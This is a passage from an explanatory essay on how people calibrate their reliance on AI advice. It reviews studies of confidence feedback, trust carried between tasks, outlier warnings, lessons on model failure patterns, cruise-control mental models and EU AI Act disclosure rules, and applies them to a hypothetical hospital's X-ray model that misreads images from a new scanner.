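People corrected surprisingly quickly for confidence that was too high or too low, but found it much harder to correct for reversed confidence. In the group that saw reversed confidence, 44% of participants were still at 60% accuracy or below over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

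Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a model of learning. If the AI reports confidence $c$, a person believes it is right with probability $v$, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how much weight they give its confidence. A negative $w$ means that they take high confidence as a bad sign. After each trial, $w$ changes by

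$$\alpha\,(g - v)\log\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $g$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ is the person's learning rate. General trust changes in a similar way.

The average participant started with $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, so an AI that reported 90% confidence seemed about 89% likely to be right. If it turned out to be wrong, $w$ would fall to about −0.29 in a single trial for people who mastered the reversed version, because their learning rate for such errors was about 0.50. For those who didn't master it, the rate was about 0.015 and $w$ would fall only to 0.66.

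### When feedback is late or missing

This result may not carry over to a hospital. In the equation, a person without $g$ has no error to learn from, so neither $b$ nor $w$ changes. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or absent feedback would probably make learning harder. Their participants also faced the same distortion in every trial, whereas a radiologist would have to notice that a previously reliable confidence score had become unreliable.

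Even prompt feedback might not help much if the affected inputs are rare and unmarked, because the radiologist would learn from about 95% of the confirmed diagnoses that the model's confidence is as reliable as ever. If the hospital confirmed one diagnosis in a hundred, it would take 100 days to collect 50 confirmed diagnoses from the second scanner.

In some jobs, people never learn whether a decision was right. Lu and Yin give the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so cannot find out how that applicant would have done. If a shift made a model reject good applicants, the staff who followed its advice would see nothing wrong.

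### Trust carried from one task to the next

People who use one AI system for several tasks may also carry expectations from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do three tasks in random order with the same simulated assistant. Its answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

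Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Some of this could reflect people who are optimistic about AI in general. However, when Biswas and colleagues left the earlier estimate out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the new estimate, which suggests that experience on one task affected expectations about another.

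Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response. This seems too strict, because people might reasonably expect an assistant that is bad at grammar to be bad at other things too. Their finding about learning within a task is more worrying. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. For example, someone who believes the AI is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen ten of its answers, should lower the estimate by 6.4 percentage points after one mistake. Someone who adjusted half as much would lower it by about 3.

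Carried-over trust matters because participants were more likely to hand over a decision when they thought the AI was accurate. They knew the task had changed, and they received feedback after every answer. Radiologists who don't know that a second scanner has arrived have less reason to revise their expectations, so they would probably carry over even more of their old trust.

Distrust of one model can also spread to others. Biswas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. If the X-ray model failed publicly, doctors might start to reject good advice from the hospital's other software.

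### Warnings at the moment of decision

If people don't adjust to unfamiliar inputs on their own, software could tell them when an input is unfamiliar. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested this on people who could adjust an AI's numerical predictions. Ideally, people should adjust predictions more for outliers (inputs unlike the training data) than for ordinary inputs. But people who saw a mixture adjusted both kinds by amounts that were too similar. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind. For example, if the right adjustment is 2 for ordinary inputs and 10 for outliers, someone who adds 6 every time will be wrong by 4 on both.

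In a second experiment, participants saw a warning when an input's values were outliers, which reduced the distance between their predictions and the best prediction by 35% on average. An endorsement, which told them that an input was ordinary, reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. The results don't show separately how often people accepted wrong predictions or rejected right ones, because they adjusted numbers instead of choosing between two answers.

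The warnings also depended on knowing which values to check. A hospital that recorded the scanner used for each image could warn radiologists about every image from a new scanner. If the relevant variable is unknown, the hospital needs a detector, which will raise false alarms. The nearest evidence on false alarms comes from a third experiment, which used inputs only marginally outside the training range, where the model might still do well. Warnings and endorsements remained effective. But these inputs were still outside the range, so the experiment did not test what happens when most warnings concern ordinary inputs.

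False alarms could matter a great deal at the hospital. Of the 68 images that the weak detector flags each day, most of them from the first scanner, the model reads about 81% correctly. If a flag makes radiologists rely on their own reading instead of the model's, it will reduce errors only if they are right on more than 81% of the flagged images. If the detector flagged only the second scanner's images, that threshold would fall to 60%. Radiologists who later learned the diagnoses would also see that the model was right on about four in five flagged images, and might reasonably start to ignore the flags.

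Endorsements, which tell radiologists that an image is ordinary, carry a different risk. The detector accepts 30 of the second scanner's images each day, and the model misreads about 12 of them. Endorsing those 30 images would encourage radiologists to trust the model where it is often wrong, and even a missing flag might have some of this effect. The hospital should therefore avoid endorsements until it has a much better detector. It could test the warnings by showing them to a random half of its radiologists and having other doctors check a sample of both groups' reports. Those doctors would count the model's wrong answers that each group accepted separately from the right answers it rejected.

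## Teaching users about failures nobody has fully described

A radiologist at the hypothetical hospital who sees no warning on an image can only go by what they already know about the model. The hospital could teach its radiologists named failure patterns, such as "Don't rely on the model for images from the second scanner." It could also teach them that models often fail on unfamiliar inputs, or teach them a habit of checking, such as reading each X-ray before looking at the model's answer.

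Someone needs to know the defining variable only to teach named patterns, and even then a reliable sign of it may be enough. If the second scanner prints the letter L in a new font, radiologists could learn to distrust the model whenever they see that font, even though the font itself doesn't cause the model's errors. The lesson would stop working if a software update changed the font. Radiologists can act on the general fact only if they can tell which images are unfamiliar. A habit of checking doesn't require them to recognize unfamiliar images, but it takes time and works only if they can often find the right answer without the model.

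### Turning errors into lessons

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a system that finds failure patterns, describes them in words and teaches them to users. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide this process into four stages:

1. Developers run the model on labelled examples and separate the right answers from the wrong ones.
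2. A program looks for groups of errors and describes each group in words.
3. Developers turn the descriptions into guidelines, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable", and users practise applying them.
4. An experiment measures whether the teaching helped.

For the second stage, Mozannar and colleagues wrote a program called IntegrAI. For each example, it needs the model's error, the answer of a person working alone, and a record of whether someone who could see the model's answer chose to use it. It uses this data to search for groups of similar examples on which people rely on the model too much or too little.

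In IntegrAI, a language model first describes how 15 examples from a group differ from five outside it. IntegrAI then searches for an outside example that fits the description and an inside example that doesn't, adds both to the examples, and has the model revise the description. In one illustration, the group consists of photographs of empty highways at night. The first description omits that the roads are empty, because the captions mention cars only when they are present. Adding a photograph of a busy street at night fixes this.

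Users then take a short lesson on each group. They judge one example, find out whether they and the model were right, and read the description along with advice to use or ignore the model. They repeat any lesson they got wrong.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested these lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, with help from the language model GPT-3.5. Everyone who worked with a model first read a card that gave the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on some types of input, so the experiments measured what the lessons added beyond the card.

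| Who answered | Traffic lights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the model, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the model and on-screen advice, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042). They made no difference on MMLU.

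It isn't clear that the descriptions caused the improvement on traffic lights. Another group scored 80.4% after practising with feedback on examples that Domino had selected, without seeing any descriptions. Mozannar and colleagues note that this wasn't significantly better than no lessons, and take it as evidence that practice alone doesn't explain the gain. But the gap between 82.6% and 80.4% is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of lesson works better.

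For the failure on MMLU, they blame the wide gap in ability between people and the model. They add that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so users already had some warning. Judging a lesson by the accuracy of the final answers can also mislead. Suppose the model answers 40% of the questions in some subject correctly and a person working alone answers 35%. If the lesson teaches the person to ignore the model there, it has worked, but their score will fall by five points.

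### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham and colleagues set out to find which stage had let the MMLU lessons down. They began by asking whether language models have failure patterns worth teaching at all. For a group of examples $G$, they define

$$\text{coverage}(G) = \frac{\text{errors in } G}{\text{all errors}}, \qquad \text{error ratio}(G) = \frac{\text{errors in } G}{\text{right answers in } G}.$$

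A pattern with low coverage rarely comes up, and one with a low error ratio mostly makes users reject correct answers. An error ratio of 0.5 means the model is wrong on one example in three. The next table shows both measures for a day's 1,000 X-rays at the hospital, on which the model makes 115 errors. The pacemaker figures are invented.

| Description | Errors | Right answers | Coverage | Error ratio |
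|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any image | 115 | 885 | 100% | 0.13 |
| From the second scanner | 20 | 30 | 17% | 0.67 |
| From the second scanner, with a pacemaker | 4 | 1 | 3% | 4.0 |

The pattern in the middle row is the best one to teach. "Any image" would cover every error, but radiologists couldn't use it to tell errors from right answers, and the pacemaker pattern would rarely apply.

Stringham and colleagues looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5 in data that people had already sorted into topics. One dataset, MathCAMPS, has 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by 49 curriculum standards. GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. The researchers excluded a standard with 0% accuracy as an outlier, although problems that a model never solves would be an obvious thing to warn users about.

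So teachable patterns do exist. But even a perfect lesson on GPT-4o's one pattern would not cover the other 89% of its errors, and lessons on a medical model that developers have already improved may also miss most of its errors. A hospital could lower the threshold to find more patterns, but radiologists would then reject more right answers and have more to remember.

### How well programs recovered known patterns

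Next, Stringham and colleagues hid the topic labels and tested whether programs could rediscover the patterns. A language model rated how well the generated descriptions matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The score is the average rating of the best matches. The researchers judged that a description rated 4 is usually detailed enough to teach, while one rated 3 often omits something important.

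| Method | MathCAMPS | MMLU, mathematics | MMLU, health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show GPT-4o the errors and ask what they share | 2.9 to 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Compare errors with right answers (D5) | 2.4 to 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| IntegrAI | 3.0 to 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Cluster the errors by their features (mapper graphs) | 3.0 to 3.7 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

The MathCAMPS column gives the range across the models whose errors the methods had to describe. For abstract algebra, asking GPT-4o directly produced a description that mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups. IntegrAI's description was about complex mathematical problem-solving and would fit most of the dataset.

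These scores probably overstate how well the methods would describe unknown failures. A method loses no points for also producing false descriptions, which users would then have to learn. Stringham and colleagues also told IntegrAI and D5 how many patterns to look for, which developers won't know when the patterns themselves are unknown. The test covered only topics that somebody had already named, so it can't show whether any of these methods would discover a variable like a scanner's response function.

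They suggest that the MMLU lessons may not have worked because IntegrAI's descriptions were poor. This is plausible, but they reported a large benefit in their own experiment on people, which used the descriptions from those same lessons.

### Learning to anticipate errors

In that experiment, 20 people read 20 MMLU questions and, without having to answer them, said whether they would use the model for each one, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then took lessons on the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again in a new order. Eighteen of the 20 people improved, and the average score rose by 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect (p = 0.0009).

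The average hides big differences between subjects. These are some of the scores that Stringham and colleagues report:

| Questions | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
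| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| No taught description applies | 0.00 | 0.63 |

Participants' predictions improved almost only in subjects that the lesson mentioned. They got worse in subjects that it didn't mention but that resembled something it did. Participants had learned that the model did well on questions related to sociology, and they seem to have counted moral scenarios as sociology. Before the lesson, they predicted that the model would fail on 16 of the moral questions they saw, and afterwards on three. They also seem to have applied a warning about calculations to statistics and machine learning.

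This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to teach an incomplete list. Participants were reasonably suspicious of the model on moral questions at first, and the lesson removed that suspicion. Similarly, a radiologist who learns that the model does well on clear images might stop checking clear images from a scanner that nobody has mentioned.

In the bottom row of the table, participants scored a point for recognising that no taught description applied, which is narrower than learning to handle unfamiliar questions. Their score of zero before the lesson isn't surprising, because they hadn't yet seen any descriptions. A right answer also doesn't show that they could predict whether the model would fail.

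That row may also account for much of the overall improvement. Five of the 20 questions were of this kind. If all questions counted equally, a rise from 0.00 to 0.63 on those five would raise the average by about 16 percentage points. The overall gain was 11 points for participants with a graduate-level background in computer science and 20 points for the rest, so the net improvement on the other 15 questions may have been small.

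The design has other weaknesses. Participants saw the same questions twice, and no control group answered them twice without a lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from repetition. Stringham and colleagues first tried to recruit strangers online, but many misunderstood the task or gave nonsensical reasons, so the researchers turned to friends and doctoral students in their own field. These participants may be better than most people at applying written descriptions. Predicting an error is also easier than rejecting a wrong answer already on the screen.

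People also struggle to work out patterns for themselves. In an earlier experiment recounted by Mozannar and colleagues, participants wrote their own descriptions of where a simulated model did well or badly, and only half were accurate. Participants who got the descriptions right performed significantly better. This is a good reason to give users descriptions once developers have tested them.

### A general lesson in doubt

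A lesson that doesn't name a failure pattern can't lead users to apply the wrong one, but it may make them trust the model less on every input. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied how teaching laypeople about machine learning in general affects their reliance on models. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tried a more active lesson in which people looked for an AI's mistakes.

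The study's 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests. They gave an answer, saw the AI's advice with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 80% of the reviews. Between two rounds of ten reviews, most participants did an exercise with eight other reviews, four of which the AI had got wrong. They corrected the highlighted words, said whether the advice was right, and got feedback. A control group judged the same eight reviews using the steps from the main rounds, without feedback.

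He and colleagues measured underreliance and overreliance separately, using only reviews where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The table shows averages for participants who did the exercise.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |
| Final accuracy on all reviews | 67% | 63% |

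Underreliance rose by eight percentage points and overreliance by three. Accuracy fell, and only that change was clearly significant. He et al. suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people rely on it too little, and underreliance rose most among those who saw its mistakes first. However, the changes in reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly between the exercise groups and the control group. The session took 51 minutes on average, so tiredness may have contributed.

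The exercise also suited these participants poorly because they already underestimated the AI. On average, they thought it had been right on about 5.8 of ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. Practising on reviews where half its advice was wrong was unlikely to correct that. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) links overreliance to misjudging the AI's competence and underreliance to misjudging one's own. A hospital should therefore find out how its radiologists judge the model's competence and their own before it tries to make them more sceptical.

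A general loss of trust in the model can do harm even when some inputs have shifted. Suppose radiologists working alone are right on 80% of images from either scanner, and a lesson leads them to replace the model's answer with their own on a random tenth of all images. This prevents one error a day on images from the second scanner, where the model is right 60% of the time, but adds 9.5 on images from the first, where it is right 90% of the time. With these accuracies, replacing answers at random would reduce total errors only if more than a third of all images came from the second scanner.

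### A habit of checking

Radiologists could read every X-ray before seeing the model's answer, whether or not the image looks unusual. In a study by He and colleagues, all participants worked in this order, but their average accuracy over both rounds was 64%, compared with the AI's 80%. Forming an opinion first helps little if people then can't tell whether to believe their own answer or the model's.

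The hospital could instead send every image on which the radiologist and the model disagree to another doctor, which wouldn't require anyone to know that a second scanner existed. If radiologists are right on 80% of images and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they will disagree with it on 80% of the images it misreads, whichever scanner took them. The other doctor would see 16 of the second scanner's 20 daily misreadings and 76 of the first scanner's 95.

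This would be expensive. The radiologist's diagnosis would also differ from the model's whenever only the model was right, so the other doctor would have about 269 images to read each day. If the radiologist and the model both misdiagnose difficult images, the check would find fewer errors. A hospital that can't afford to check every image could check all those whose diagnosis would lead to a risky treatment.

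Radiologists should check the model's answer against the image, not against the model's explanation. One study found that explanations can give people an illusion of understanding, which may lead them to rely on the model too much.

### Drivers and the limits of cruise control

Users may forget even a correct lesson, especially one about failures they never encounter. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and a set distance from the car ahead, but its sensors can't handle every situation. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) states that users are partly or totally unaware of some of its limits, and that many trust it too much.

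Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how the first description of the system drivers receive affects them later. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment. Fifty-one drivers each read one of three descriptions and then drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks. They all used identical cruise control.

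Drivers also had a visual task to do on a screen while driving. If they did less of it as a difficult situation approached, this was evidence that they expected the cruise control to have trouble.

| Description | Trust and acceptance | Awareness of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grew steadily | Drivers slowed down on the screen task when problems were likely |
| Left out the problems | Fell steadily and didn't recover | Drivers did so only after meeting a problem |
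| Added problems that never occurred | Started lower, then grew | Drivers began to forget these problems by the second drive |

The results support telling users about limits, since problems that drivers already knew about didn't reduce trust when they occurred. Even unnecessary warnings lowered trust only at first. But drivers tended to forget limits they never encountered. This also happened on real roads, where 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. The dissertation recommends periodic reminders.

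Only 17 people read each description, and the researchers knew all the limits of the cruise control. Drivers could also see at once when it failed to respond. Radiologists who never hear about the second scanner may sign a wrong report without noticing the error, so they could take much longer to learn what the description left out. Forgetting is also a bigger problem when the failure is rare, because radiologists might forget a warning about an unusual kind of image before they see one.

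### What instructions for use must disclose

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, the known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. They must also disclose any "known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether in normal use or in reasonably foreseeable misuse.

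"Foreseeable" covers more than the failures a provider has observed. Published experiments have found that the make of scanner can have large effects, so a provider that never tested for them could hardly call them unforeseeable. It would be harder to decide whether a provider should have foreseen the effect of one machine's response function. The term excludes variables that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and no duty to disclose could cover those, because the provider would have nothing to disclose.

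The Act's provisions on data may therefore be more useful when the variables are unknown. Where appropriate, the instructions must specify what input data the system needs, or give other relevant information about the training, validation and test data. Suppose they state that all the training images came from adults at one hospital, on one make of scanner. A radiographer who installs a different make can then see the mismatch, even if nobody yet knows that response functions matter. Like the statement of scope that Farquhar and Gal propose, such information can include only recorded properties, but the provider doesn't have to know which of them cause failures.

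### Writing and updating the lesson

The hospital's lesson should start with what the training and test images had in common, since this can help radiologists recognise an unfamiliar image without a list of failures. It should then give a few named patterns that have passed a test on new images and have a high enough coverage and error ratio to be worth remembering.

Examples of where a pattern doesn't apply are as important as examples of where it does, given what happened with moral scenarios. A lesson that the model often misreads dark images from the second scanner should also include a dark image from the first scanner that the model reads correctly. Statements about the model's strengths need even more care, because they encourage people to stop checking. "The model was right on 90% of images from the first scanner in March" is safer than "the model does well on clear images".

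The lesson should also say that the list is incomplete and that the model may still get an image wrong when the image matches none of the patterns. Radiologists need ways to act on this warning, such as forming their own opinion before seeing the model's output, asking a colleague if they disagree with the model, and reporting the image if the model turns out to be wrong. Those reports may help the developers find new patterns.

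Until someone identifies the second scanner, the hospital can tell radiologists only that recent images differ from older ones and that the model may be less accurate on some of them. It should also explain what to do until the investigation ends, such as asking for a second reading of every flagged image. A vague warning with no end date would probably just lower trust in the model. Once staff confirm the cause, they can replace the warning with one that names the failure pattern.

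The hospital should revise the lesson whenever it confirms a new failure pattern, changes its equipment or diagnostic criteria, or receives a new version of the model. An update may fix an old failure, and radiologists who still remember the warning will then reject the model's correct answers, so the revised lesson should list the patterns that no longer apply. Short reminders between revisions could focus on failures radiologists haven't seen recently.

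### Testing on failures left out of the lesson

A test that includes only the taught patterns would miss any harm the lesson does on other cases. Suppose radiologists accept half of the model's 115 daily errors, and a lesson about the second scanner halves that rate for the scanner's 20 errors, so they accept five fewer a day. If the lesson also makes them trust the model more on everything it doesn't mention, and they accept 60% of the other 95 errors instead of 50%, they accept 9.5 more of those. A rise of just over five percentage points on those errors would cancel the benefit.

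The hospital can test for this by leaving some known failures out of the lesson. If the developers have confirmed six patterns, they could divide them into two sets of three and randomly assign radiologists to three groups. One group would learn set A, another set B, and the third only the general part of the lesson. All three would then judge the same new images, which would include all six patterns along with ordinary images. Each pattern would be taught to one group but not the others, so a difference in difficulty between the sets couldn't explain the result.

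The developers should report how many of the model's wrong answers each group accepted and how many of its right answers each group rejected, separately for taught patterns, left-out patterns and ordinary images. If the groups that learned named patterns accept more errors on the left-out patterns than the group that learned only the general part, then learning named patterns is falsely reassuring users. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors accepted, with 80% power, would take about 385 judgements of misread images per group, or somewhat more because judgements by the same radiologist tend to be alike. A single hospital may not have enough radiologists for that and could share the test with other hospitals.

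Developers can only choose to leave a failure out of the lesson if they have already described it, and described failures are probably easier to recognise than ones nobody has found. For a harder test, the hospital could record which version of the lesson each radiologist took and wait for new failures to emerge. When staff identify one, they can go back to the reports signed before its discovery and count how often radiologists accepted the model's wrong answers. If the hospital had first given the lesson to a random half of its radiologists, it could compare the two halves on a failure that neither the radiologists nor the lesson's writers knew about.
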